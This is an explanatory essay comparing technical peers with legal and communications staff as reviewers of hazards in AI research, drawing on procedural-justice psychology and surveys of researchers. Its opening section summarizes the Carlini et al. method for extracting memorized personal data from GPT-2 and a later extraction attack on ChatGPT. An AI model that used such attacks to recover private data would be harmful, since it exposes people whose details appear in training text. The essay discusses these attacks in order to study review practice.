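# Technical peers versus legal and communications staff as reviewers of AI research hazards

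## What is hazard review, and who does it in AI organizations?

Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems check their research papers before publishing them. In hazard review, which is part of that check, a reviewer considers whether publishing the research could harm people outside the organization (the hazard), and what the authors should change, delay or withhold. The reviewer may be a fellow researcher, a lawyer, or someone from the policy or communications staff. These people notice different things and report to different managers. They may also differ in perceived legitimacy, meaning the authors' belief that a reviewer has the right to decide and that they ought to comply. Much of the difficulty is that a reviewer whom researchers respect may be their friend, while one with no ties to them may know little about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs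 learn from data.

A simple example involves language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that such a model can repeat private details from the text it learned from. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released, to generate 200,000 passages in each of three ways. They then looked for passages that GPT-2 rated as much more probable than expected from a comparison measure, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. This comparison helps separate text that is predictable because it is repetitive from text such as a stranger's address, which is easy to predict only if the model has memorized it. Of 1,800 passages they selected by this and similar methods, 604 were copies of training text, and 16 gave contact details of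 private individuals. In one case GPT-2 produced a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The hazard is that a reader could copy the method and use it on a model with more sensitive training data. Carlini and colleagues addressed this in an ethics section. They chose GPT-2 partly because its training text came from the public web, so anything they recovered was already public. They masked personal details, got permission from the person in their main example, and told OpenAI what they had found. They acknowledged that masking gives limited protection, because anyone who learns of the weakness can run the attack, but they judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the harm. They also released code for the attack. In hazard review, someone other than the authors examines these same decisions, such as whether to release the code with the paper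 and whether to warn companies that train models on private email before publication.

Answering requires some forecasting. GPT-2 was a small public model, but the authors expected their attack to apply to any language model. Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) described a new attack that made ChatGPT, a commercial product, output training text 150 times as often as earlier attacks had. A reviewer in 2020 who considered only the harm to people in GPT-2's data would have missed most of the risk.

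### Hazard and company risk

Company risk is the harm that publishing a paper could do to the organization itself, such as lawsuits, disclosed trade secrets or bad press. A reviewer who calls a paper "risky" may mean hazard or company risk, and may not have worked out which.

A reviewer who cares only about the person affected and one who cares only about the company will sometimes ask for the same change. If Carlini and colleagues had printed someone's phone number unmasked and without permission, strangers could have called that person, and Google, which employed several of the researchers, could have faced a complaint. Either reviewer would have asked them to mask the number.

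In the same paper, describing the hazard conflicted with limiting the company's risk. A draft said leaks of this sort could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but the authors removed the mention of those legal risks after company reviews, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Nicholas Carlini listed further edits in an email to colleagues, which Reuters saw and described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). By his account, Google's lawyers made the authors delete references to Google technology, the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

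Google trains language models, so a paper under its own name suggesting that such models may break the law is awkward for the company. But that warning could help a firm deciding whether to train a model on its customers' email, and it could help the customers too. The edits left the attack in the paper but removed part of the reason for defending against it, so if they changed the hazard at all, they probably made it slightly worse. Google disputed Carlini's reading, saying that it had no issue with the topic and had edited thoroughly because the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That may well explain why the edits removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it is a weaker explanation for why they removed a finding.

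Each kind of harm can also occur alone. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models. News that a Google model scored badly hurts nobody outside Google. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, feared that employees studying how to make AI safe would stumble on ways to make it more powerful. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* had staff mark every project secret, private or public. Publishing such an insight might hurt many people while only helping Conjecture's reputation.

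When a lab tightens its review, an outsider cannot infer that it is looking for hazards. The Financial Times reported in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and made researchers collect several approvals to keep a competitive edge. Meta added a round of review for FAIR, its fundamental research lab, and Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that some members took it badly. Carlini left DeepMind for its rival Anthropic, and in *Career Update* (2025) he gave the growing difficulty of getting papers approved as a main reason.

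Departures like his may be adding up. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, DeepMind now gains about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one it loses, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened the lab's appeal to research-minded staff, but their only evidence is that the timing fits.

### What each reviewer looks for

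A technical peer is a reviewer who does research in the authors' field or a nearby one. Years of running experiments teach peers to judge whether a result is real, whether an attack on one model will work on another, and how much skill a stranger would need to repeat the work. A hazard reviewer needs all of these skills, but also needs to know who would want to use an attack. Peers spend most of their time on their own research and fit reviewing around it. They usually answer to a research manager, who may also be the authors' manager.

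An in-house lawyer's client is the company, and in-house lawyers answer to its chief lawyer. They look for trade secrets, broken licences, privacy violations, and statements that an opponent could use in court. They will catch a hazard that already creates legal liability, such as leaked phone numbers under privacy law. If a paper makes a dangerous capability easier to build without breaking any law, a lawyer can object as a citizen but has no obvious professional grounds for doing so.

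Policy staff deal with governments. They consider how a regulator or legislator will read a paper, and they normally report to the company's head of government relations. At AI labs, "policy" also covers people who study AI's effects on society and write papers of their own. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for AI as capable as humans, belonged to this second group and experienced publication review as an author. Fortune (2024) reported that he left after more than six years, having found the limits on what he could say in published research increasingly restrictive.

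Communications staff learn to read a sentence as a journalist or an angry customer would. This helps somewhat in spotting hazards, since they may see how people will misread a finding and act on the misreading. But their job is to protect the company's reputation, and they report to a head of communications who has the same job.

Companies combine these people in different ways. Google's "sensitive topics" review had researchers consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects. Conjecture gave the job to its leadership. Its *Information Hazard Policy* gives one "infohazard coordinator" access to every secret project. The chief executive holds the post, and the chief scientist, the chief technology officer and the research leads are next in line, with no lawyer or press officer among them. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann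 and colleagues, reviews the literature on how labs decide what to release and concludes that a responsible policy is difficult to design, partly because AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk. None of the professions above specifically trains its members to judge that risk.

### Independence from the authors and from the employer

People who call for an "independent" reviewer can mean someone with no personal, career or intellectual stake in the authors' success, or someone who can decide against the employer's interest without penalty. A reviewer can easily have one kind of independence without the other.

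Technical peers are often not independent of the authors. In a specialized field, the people who understand a paper best have often written with its authors or hope to, and some have built their own work on the same idea. A reviewer who is a rival may instead be biased against the paper. An in-house lawyer has usually never worked with the authors and gains nothing from their citations, but the lawyer's job is to protect the organization, so the lawyer is not independent of the employer.

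Technical peers also lack full independence from their employer, as does everyone else on the payroll. When he left DeepMind, Carlini remarked that a company does not want anything, and that what matters is what its people want and what its processes make easy or hard. On that view, a reviewer's independence depends on practical details, such as who sets the reviewer's pay and who can overrule the decision. Conjecture is an unusual case because its coordinator is the chief executive. Nobody ranks above the coordinator in the daily running of the company, but hardly anybody has more to lose if it does badly.

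Employees do face penalties, although the clearest recent case does not involve hazard review. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers on suspicion of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. The company told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whoever is right, an employee considering a ruling against the company's interest will have noticed the firings. Outside reviewers are not on the payroll, but the company may still control what they can share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed researchers inside OpenAI for a pilot assessment of its safety systems, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

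### Twitter's internal review, step by step

Companies seldom publish the details of how they review papers, but Twitter researchers did so in a supplement to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). The study used a long-running experiment in which a random 1% of users never received the personalized timeline. It found that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This was a delicate finding for a social media company to publish, so the paper is a fair test of its review process.

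Other departments influenced the project well before the formal review. In December 2019 the authors submitted it to a process that allots staff time among research projects, and it was approved as high-impact work for the company. Later the public policy team objected that the early results covered only the United States and the United Kingdom, so the authors added every other country for which they could get good data. Several teams also distrusted the single set of media-bias ratings behind the news analysis, so the authors licensed a second. Both changes improved the science, and the policy staff who prompted the first were not technical peers.

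The formal review began on 27 August 2020. Huszár and colleagues list five sets of reviewers:

| Reviewer | What the reviewer checks | Closest concern |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy team | The paper's likely effect on public policy | Unclear; could cover either kind of harm |
| Investor relations team | Whether the paper reveals facts that securities rules restrict | Company risk |
| Intellectual property lawyers | Company secrets, and licences for other people's data | Company risk |
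| Communications team | Consistent terminology, and plans for blog posts and tweets | Company risk |
| Two technical reviewers | Technical contribution, rigour and presentation | Quality of the research |

The four teams had to approve the paper, while the technical reviewers on the same list were asked to comment on it. The authors nominated these reviewers, who were usually Twitter employees, so they were weak on both kinds of independence. The rules explicitly barred the communications team from changing the interpretation or presentation of the findings. No reviewer suggested any changes, and the manuscript had reached a journal editor by 25 September, within a month.

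Twitter could refuse to let a paper be published, but as far as the authors knew, it never had. This is some evidence that its review was lenient. The evidence is limited because the authors were writing about their own employer, and because the company could decline to give staff time to a project it found unpromising, long before there was a paper to refuse.

Nobody on the list was assigned to review the paper for hazards. A hazard reviewer might have asked whether party strategists could use the measurements to learn what the ranking favours. That concern may have been easy to dismiss, since the paper reports averages over large groups. Someone on the policy team may have considered it, but the process did not require anyone to do so.

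The review closest to a hazard check was not on the list. In place of an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people at American universities, Twitter's legal and privacy teams reviewed the project's use of personal data. They completed a data protection impact assessment and decided that users needed no further notice or chance to consent. The teams did consider harm to people outside the company, but they looked at how the researchers handled users' data, whereas hazard comes from what readers do with the results.

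Ethics review of research with human participants has decades of rules behind it, but AI researchers still report it inconsistently. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to search the proceedings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, for papers that had collected data from people. Among these, 53.6% of the NeurIPS papers and 9.9% of the AAAI papers reported independent ethical review.

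## Why does it matter who the reviewer is?

Suppose a company lawyer and a colleague who builds language models each review a different researcher's paper describing an attack on such models. Both reviewers ask for the code to be held back for six months, and both give the same reasons. The colleague will probably meet less resistance. Part of the explanation may be that the colleague knows more about attacks. Social psychologists offer another explanation from research on procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision rather than what it decides. They argue that people look to an authority's conduct for signs of their own standing, and that these signs matter more when the authority belongs to their group. Their evidence comes mostly from workers and students, so applying it to AI researchers takes some care.

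### Two explanations for the appeal of fair procedures

Thibaut and Walker proposed the first explanation in 1975, as Ståhl (2006) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Determinants of fairness-based and favorability-based reactions to authorities' decisions*. They argued that people like fair procedures because these help them get what they want. For example, an author who can argue with a reviewer before the ruling has a better chance of keeping the code in the paper. Psychologists call the opportunity to argue one's case before a decision "voice", and they call this explanation "instrumental" because it treats voice as a means to a better outcome.

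Tyler and Lind proposed a different explanation, the relational model, in 1992. They assume that people need to belong to groups they value and want to know whether those groups value them. People can't observe this directly, so they infer it from how authorities treat them, because an authority usually represents the whole group. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people look for neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. An authority is neutral if it bases decisions on a full and accurate assessment of the facts, and respectful if it treats people with the dignity due to full members of the group. People trust its motives if they believe it will consider their needs and is sincerely trying to be fair.

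During hazard review, an author can easily tell whether a reviewer was polite and can ask a few questions to find out whether the reviewer read the appendix. The reviewer's motives are harder to judge. A lawyer may ask for the same cut to protect the public or the company, so the author has to guess, and the reviewer's job is an obvious clue. This is probably the simplest reason why authors can react differently to the same request depending on who makes it.

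The two explanations have different implications for a reviewer who has to say no. Huo (2003) points out that regulating people means giving them outcomes they dislike. If people care only about outcomes, regulation becomes a power struggle, and the authority has to rely on threats, sanctions and expensive surveillance. Hazard review would face the same problem, since a reviewer who approves everything is no use. But if authors also care about how the reviewer treats them, the reviewer can sometimes refuse them and keep their cooperation.

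Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people judged a procedure fairer when they could express a view, even after learning that it would not affect the decision. This is difficult to explain if people value voice only as a way to win, though winning may still matter. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports a study that asked Salvadorans about their government and about a procedure for seeking redress when someone had violated their rights. Their ratings of trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness both because they cared about outcomes and because they cared about being respected. Both reasons seem to apply to hazard review, since a reviewer with trustworthy motives shows the author respect and is also less likely to suppress the paper for a bad reason.

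People are also poor at predicting which consideration will matter most to them. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) set out to reconcile the two models. As Ståhl summarizes their findings, people expect to prefer the procedure likely to give them the most, but after going through one, they judge it mainly by how they were treated. A researcher asked to choose a reviewer in advance may therefore pick the one most likely to say yes. That choice is weak evidence of whose refusal the researcher would later respect, so surveys of whom researchers say they trust call for caution.

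Most experiments in this field vary voice, which is only one part of a fair procedure. Ståhl lists six rules that Leventhal proposed in 1980, including consistency between people, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. A hazard review could give authors a voice and still break these rules. For example, it might give every author a long and courteous hearing, then make one team withhold the kind of code another team had released a month earlier.

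### Authorities from inside and outside the group

An in-group authority is a decision-maker whom people see as a member of a group they identify with, and any other decision-maker is an out-group authority. If the relational model is right, a snub from an in-group authority should hurt more, because it suggests that people's own group thinks little of them. A snub from an out-group authority is weaker evidence of that, so people should care less about how they are treated and more about what they get.

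Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, tested this on people who belonged to two groups. They surveyed members of four ethnically based work unions at a public-sector organization about a conflict with a supervisor, and analysed the 221 cases in which the supervisor came from a different ethnic group. Such a supervisor is an outsider in one respect and a colleague in another, as a company lawyer is to a machine learning researcher.

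The workers rated how honest and polite the supervisor had been, and how hard the supervisor had tried to do the right thing by them. They also rated how favourable the outcome was and how willing they had been to accept the decision. Huo and colleagues sorted the workers by loyalty, using their answers about pride in belonging to the organization and to their ethnic group, and estimated how strongly the supervisor's treatment of them and the outcome each predicted acceptance.

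| Workers' loyalties | Number | Weight on treatment | Weight on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong to employer, weak to ethnic group | 35 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Strong to both | 73 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Weak to employer, strong to ethnic group | 62 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Each weight is the expected change in acceptance, in standard deviations, when the rating of treatment or outcome rises by one standard deviation and the other rating stays the same. Workers who were loyal to both their ethnic group and their employer responded almost exactly like those who were loyal only to their employer. Only workers who were loyal just to their ethnic group cared mainly about the outcome, and their weight on treatment was too small to distinguish from zero. So strong loyalty to an ethnic group did not weaken the employer's authority as long as workers were also loyal to the employer.

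This result is encouraging, but a survey cannot establish what caused it. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that fair treatment may have made people proud of their employer. Only 29% of the people they wrote to replied. Those still angry about a conflict were probably more likely to reply, and they may have marked the supervisor down on every question. In a simpler comparison of workers with strong and weak ties to the employer, the weights on treatment for acceptance were 0.54 and 0.32, and the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only when the researchers compared the last group in the table with the other two.

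Experiments can give better evidence because the researcher decides which authority each person faces. Smith and colleagues (1998) proposed that how an authority treats people matters more when the authority represents a group they belong to and value. According to Ståhl, their experiments supported this for feelings of respect and, to some extent, self-worth. He notes that the experiments did not show a greater willingness to accept decisions, which is what a hazard reviewer needs.

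Ståhl's thesis aimed to fill this gap. In two of its experiments, the procedure was fair, unfair to the participant's advantage, or unfair to the participant's disadvantage. When the authority came from the participant's own group, fairness affected ratings of the authority more, and favourable treatment affected them less. The second of these experiments found the same pattern for willingness to accept the decision. This is better evidence than the workers' survey that the authority's group matters, although belonging to a group in an experiment involves much less than belonging to a profession.

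However, Ståhl, Van Prooijen and Vermunt (2004), in *On the psychology of procedural justice*, proposed that an out-group authority's fairness would have a strong effect when people could not easily tell how good their outcome was, and their two experiments supported this. The reasoning is that people who worry about what an outsider will give them, but cannot evaluate what they got, judge the procedure instead. Authors in hazard review are often in that position. An author whose code is on hold for six months seldom knows how long other papers waited, or whether the attack would have hurt anyone. A lawyer who follows a careful procedure may therefore get more credit for it than the simple version of the theory implies.

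How strongly people identify with their own group also matters. *Friend or foe* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2006) found that how favourably an out-group member treated people affected acceptance mainly among those who identified strongly with their own group. Ståhl's thesis reports the reverse for in-group authorities, where weak identifiers reacted more to favourability. If this carries over, the acceptance of a lawyer's ruling would depend most on whether researchers liked it among those most devoted to their profession, though they might take a refusal from a fellow researcher rather well.

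These experiments rest on the assumption that people think about material gains when facing an out-group authority and about belonging when facing an in-group one. Ståhl tested this in the last part of his thesis by prompting one concern or the other. When he brought material concerns to mind, favourable treatment had a larger effect on how people rated the authority, and when he brought relationships to mind, fair treatment did. This suggests that the same author could react differently on different days. A week before a conference deadline, an author whose promotion depends on the paper may resent even a respected colleague's polite request to delay it.

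### Outsiders with a reputation for bias

People may discount fairness in outsiders because they care less about their own standing, or because they expect outsiders to be biased and see the courtesy as a show. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) tested the second explanation in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, using two experiments, each with 128 students at the University of Skövde in Sweden.

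In the first, students imagined working in the Blue department of a firm that also had a Red department. A senior Red manager would choose either the student or a member of the Red department to lead a project for an important new client. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether colleagues said the manager often favoured Red staff or never did, whether the manager let both candidates argue their case or neither, and whether the student got the position. The students then rated on a 7-point scale how willing they were to adhere to the decision.

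When the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, giving students a voice raised their acceptance from 5.94 to 6.61. When the manager had a reputation for bias, acceptance was 6.44 without voice and 6.00 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Voice also raised the students' rating of how much they respected and trusted the manager, from 3.93 to 4.89 averaged over both kinds of manager, and reputation made no clear difference here.

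Losing the position lowered ratings most for the manager with a reputation for bias. Students who got the position rated that manager 5.13, and students who lost it gave a 3.27. For the unbiased manager, the ratings were 4.97 and 4.23. Winners rated the two managers about equally, so reputation mattered mostly when the managers had bad news to deliver, as hazard reviewers often do.

The students had only imagined this situation, and every group was quite willing to accept the decision, perhaps because an imaginary decision had no real consequences for them. In the second experiment, students could win a real prize. Each sat alone at a computer and took a fake test of thinking style, and the program then labeled every student a "holistic" thinker. It labeled two other participants, a supervisor and a fellow worker, "detail-focused". The students then spent ten minutes counting squares with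 particular patterns. The supervisor would award a bonus prize to one of the two workers, and the program displayed the same number of completed tasks for both.

The supervisor's reputation in this case came from an invented survey of people who had worked with the supervisor. In one version, everyone had found the supervisor unbiased. In the other, detail-focused people had said so but holistic people had disagreed. Before the decision, the supervisor either asked the student who should get the prize or sent a message expressing no interest in the student's opinion. After learning who had won, the students reported how much they would criticize or protest against the supervisor if they could.

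| Authority's reputation | Acceptance in the firm, without voice → with voice | Protest in the laboratory, without voice → with voice |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5.94 → 6.61 | 4.36 → 2.95 |
| Biased | 6.44 → 6.00 | 3.83 → 3.63 |

Asking students for their opinion reduced protest considerably when the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased, and hardly at all otherwise. Ståhl and colleagues tested whether the students' satisfaction with their treatment explained this difference. Being asked raised satisfaction from 4.44 to 5.59 under the unbiased supervisor, but only from 4.75 to 4.91 under the biased one. When the researchers controlled for satisfaction, the joint effect of reputation and being asked on protest fell by half and was no longer significant. This fits their explanation that people see a biased authority's request for their opinion as strategic, and so get no satisfaction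 from it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the students answered all these questions in one sitting, and those who wanted to complain may have reported being dissatisfied for that reason.

The outcome again seemed to matter more under a biased authority. Students with a biased supervisor reported protest intentions of 4.09 after losing and 3.36 after winning, compared with 3.53 and 3.78 for students with an unbiased one. This pattern was only marginally significant, and Ståhl and colleagues advise some caution about it. They interpret it to mean that people who expect discrimination treat a loss as proof of it. If so, an author who complains that the lawyers cut a paper may sound self-interested but sincerely believe the decision was unfair.

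A reputation for bias removed the benefit of listening, but the averages suggest that it did not make people more resistant overall. Across the conditions with and without voice, acceptance in the first experiment was about 6.3 for the unbiased manager and 6.2 for the biased one, and protest in the second was about 3.7 for both supervisors. For a company, this means that adding a meeting with the authors to its legal review may achieve little if researchers already believe that the lawyers always side with the company. The company would have to address that belief first and, if it is true, change the lawyers' instructions.

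Denying someone voice can still make matters worse if the denial is selective. In the Swedish studies, either both candidates could argue or neither could, or the student did not know what the rival had been offered. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues (2006), in *How do people react to negative procedures*, let one participant speak and refused another. The person refused reacted worst when both the experimenter and the favoured participant belonged to another group. In a second experiment, the experimenter openly favoured the other participant, which made reactions worse only among people who had no voice. A review process that lets a famous team plead its case but sends a junior team a form email risks provoking this reaction.

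Both experiments by Ståhl and colleagues used only out-group authorities, so they cannot show whether an in-group authority with the same reputation would have done better. The researchers suspect that people would still welcome voice from an in-group authority known to favour the group, since such an authority is likely to listen and to be on their side. The experiments did not test this situation, which is close to that of an author whose reviewer is a friendly fellow researcher. If they are right, a lawyer's reputation for bias would remove the benefit of listening to the author, but a technical peer's would not.

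A peer can also be an outsider. In the experiments, the authority chose between a member of one group and a member of another. A researcher who decides whether a competing team can publish first may be closer to that situation than a lawyer, who is not choosing between the paper and one by the legal department. Ståhl and colleagues cite 1985 work by Lind and Lissak in which people reacted especially badly to losing when the judge had a personal relationship with the winner. Researchers who know about each other's friendships and feuds could easily suspect a peer of favoritism.

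### Leaders who are typical of the group

Some members seem to embody the group more than others, and psychologists call them prototypical. At an AI lab, this might be a researcher with well-known papers who still writes code and shares their colleagues' frustrations with reviewers. If members trust such a person to decide on their behalf, they may care less about how fairly the person decides.

Platow and van Knippenberg (2001), in *A Social Identity Analysis of Leadership Endorsement*, studied how 216 participants' support for a leader depended on how the leader divided resources between the leader's own group and another group. The leader either split the resources fairly or favoured one group. Participants who identified weakly with their group gave more support to fair leaders. Those who identified strongly supported a leader who was typical of their group however the leader divided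 the resources, even in the other group's favour. They supported a leader who resembled the other group only when that leader favoured their own group.

If this applies to hazard review, a lawyer who is an untypical leader could win over the most committed researchers only by approving their papers, whereas a well-liked researcher could reject their papers and keep their support. Technical peers would then be useful when a paper ought to be delayed, but they would also be hard to criticize when they get a decision wrong.

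Ullrich, Christ and van Dick (2009), in *Substitutes for Procedural Fairness*, studied fair procedure rather than the fair division of resources. In an experiment using written scenarios and a survey of people at work, they found that people could support a leader for being typical of the group instead of for giving them a say. They claim in their subtitle that people endorse such leaders whether they are fair or not. Although the survey evidence is correlational and the scenarios were hypothetical, like the imaginary promotion in Sweden, the two methods gave the same result.

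People may also judge typical leaders' conduct more generously. *How leader prototypicality affects followers' status* (2008) reports a survey in which employees who identified strongly with their organization saw typical leaders as procedurally fair. The survey measured perceptions, so those leaders may really have been fair, having risen by treating people well. But the theory behind the survey was that loyal members would see a typical leader as fair because the leader was typical. Van Dijke and de Cremer (2010) add that the usual rules of fair procedure, such as giving people a say, do not explain why people endorse leaders whom they believe to support the group's interests. Researchers may likewise support a reviewer from their own ranks because they expect that person to look after researchers.

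### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

All of these studies measured perceived legitimacy, which is what people think of an authority or whether they would go along with it. A reviewer deserves that legitimacy only if there are good grounds for giving them the decision, such as sound judgement about hazards and freedom from interests that would distort it. The experiments did not measure whether an authority meets these conditions. The Swedish students had completed as many tasks as their rivals, so there was no correct answer about who should get the prize, and the supervisor's choice could not show good or bad judgement.

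A paper on attacking language models is different, because whether the attack helps criminals doesn't depend on what the authors think of the review. Suppose a popular researcher spends an hour listening to the authors, asks for two changes of wording and approves the release of the code. The authors will be pleased and will probably make the changes. If the code then helps someone extract private emails from a commercial model, the review failed, however legitimate it seemed to those involved. A lawyer who refused to release the code after a curt exchange would have made a better decision, even if it hurt the lawyer's reputation.

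Fair procedures can lead people to comply with decisions that do not merit it, and a company could exploit this. It could invite authors to a meeting, thank them for their views and then make the cuts its lawyers had already chosen. The 1990 finding about powerless voice suggests that many authors would feel better about the cuts after such a meeting. If the cuts protected the company rather than the public, the meeting would have helped make a risk to the company look like a research hazard.

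This can't go on indefinitely. Ståhl and colleagues point to earlier work by Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick, in which voice stopped helping once people did not trust the authority to consider their views. Researchers at a lab talk to each other and submit papers to the same reviewers year after year, so a show of listening that never changes anything should eventually stop working and leave the reviewer with the reputation that made voice worthless in both Swedish experiments. But authors are likely to notice the pretence only when it harms their interests, and they have much less reason to notice that a friendly reviewer is too lenient.

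This leaves a gap when the research is applied to hazard review. The research studies the person whose case is being decided, who is the one with a complaint if the procedure is unfair. In hazard review, the people most in need of protection are outsiders, such as someone whose address a model might leak. They have no voice in the review, never meet the reviewer and aren't surveyed afterwards. High acceptance among authors is useful because authors who accept a process will probably bring it their risky work instead of hiding it, but it isn't evidence that the process protects anyone outside it.

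### Is a company lawyer an outsider?

The discussion so far treats the lawyer as an out-group authority and the fellow researcher as an in-group one. Whether that is correct depends on which group researchers have in mind. A machine learning researcher at a company belongs to both a profession and an organization, and the company's lawyer shares only the organization. The lawyer is an out-group authority in the relevant sense only if the researcher identifies more with the profession than with the organization, and the workers' survey suggests that even this is not quite enough. The problem arose among workers with weak ties to their employer. Workers with strong ties to both their ethnic group and their employer gave treatment about twice the weight they gave outcomes, even though the sample on average identified more with the ethnic group than with the organization.

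Some researchers have weak ties to their employer. Carlini, for example, left DeepMind partly over paper approvals but stayed in the same profession. But one departure is weak evidence about the researchers who stayed, and researchers also change jobs for money or better computers. At a small company whose staff joined out of concern about AI safety, belonging to the organization may mean more to a researcher than belonging to the field, and a colleague from the legal team who shares that concern may not seem like an outsider.

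Lawyers differ from researchers in expertise as well as group membership, which weakens the comparison with ethnic groups in a way that no survey of loyalties would fix. In the Swedish laboratory, everybody received the same fake test result, so the groups were arbitrary and the experiment isolated the effect of group membership. In a company, an author who resents a lawyer's edits may simply think that the lawyer has misunderstood the paper. To separate these explanations, one could compare a company lawyer with a lawyer who used to do machine learning research, or a colleague with an equally expert researcher from a competitor. If authors accepted the former researcher's rulings as readily as a colleague's, expertise would be the better explanation, and the company could solve its problem by hiring reviewers with research experience.

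Authors' reactions to a reviewer may also depend on their culture. *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* reports four studies of how people's beliefs about power affect their reactions to authorities. People who favoured a small gap in power between authorities and subordinates put more weight on how an authority treated them, while people comfortable with a large gap put more weight on whether the outcome favoured them. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so a lawyer's courtesy may matter much more to one author than to a co-author.

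People's view of who belongs to another group can also change. Ståhl reports that students in the laboratory experiment with the bonus prize saw the other group as more similar to their own when the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased and let them express their views. A lawyer who reads the experiments, explains the reason for each change and sometimes drops a request after hearing from the authors might therefore become less of an outsider over time. This would be difficult for a lawyer whose instructions don't allow any request to be dropped.

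A company could test much of this on its own staff. Huo and colleagues measured loyalty by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I am proud to belong to this organization", and the same question works for a profession. If complaints about legal review came mostly from researchers who were proud of their field but indifferent to the company, the reviewers' identity would be a plausible cause. Bad edits would be the more likely explanation if researchers who were proud of the company complained just as much.

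## Whom do machine learning researchers say they trust?

No published survey appears to have asked machine learning researchers whether they would rather have a colleague, a lawyer or a press officer judge the hazards of their work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues came closest in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where they asked researchers which organizations they trusted to shape AI and whether institutions should review research before publishing it. They collected the answers in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the results are dated.

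### Trust in organizations

Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) replied. Respondents imagined that an organization had strong influence over the development and use of advanced AI. They rated how much they trusted it to use that influence "in the best interests of the public", from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organizations drawn at random from a longer list, so each score comes from only part of the sample.

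| Organization | Average trust (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | Above 2 |
| Intergovernmental research organizations | Above 2 |
| Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups | 1.89 |
| Most Western technology companies | Moderate |
| National militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook | Low |

The organizations that researchers trusted most are run by scientists and have no AI products to sell. Respondents may have valued the lack of products more, but neither trait alone explains the ratings. Facebook scored low despite having a large laboratory of machine learning researchers, and militaries scored low even though they don't sell anything. Since the question was about the public interest, respondents probably considered each organization's purpose.

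If researchers trust people for their scientific expertise, they should also trust a technical peer on the company's payroll to review hazards. If they trust organizations with nothing to sell, the peer's employment is as much a problem as the company lawyer's, and a scientist from outside the company would be a better choice. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no item for a scientist who works for a company or a lawyer who doesn't.

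Zhang and colleagues also point out that the most trusted organizations had little to do with developing or managing AI. Researchers may trust them partly for that reason, since an organization with no power over researchers has had few chances to disappoint them. If a scientific association began telling people to withhold their code, its trust score might soon drop below 2.

Researchers' trust also differs from the general public's, so polls of the public are a poor substitute for asking researchers. Americans surveyed in 2018 rated the US military among the most trustworthy organizations, whereas the researchers had fairly low trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked. The researchers trusted international bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union more than the American public did.

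### Support for review before publication

Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". They defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious and informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

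Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract of their journal article that a strong majority supports review. In a later summary they write "a majority", which is more accurate because about two thirds of the supporters agreed only somewhat. The majority could also disappear if the people who didn't reply were counted. If 45% of them supported review, about 47% of everyone contacted would support it.

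The definition is milder than the hazard review that companies practise. It describes a discussion but does not specify who takes part or whether anyone can stop the paper, so the 59% combines people who pictured quite different processes. An author could support a serious conversation about ethics and still object to a reviewer with a veto. Someone who disagreed with the statement might have pictured a particular reviewer, such as a company lawyer, and might have accepted a different one.

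Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety and among those who thought it deserved more priority. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety broadly, as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3% of respondents had never heard of it, and 15% were very familiar with it. 68% wanted it to have higher priority.

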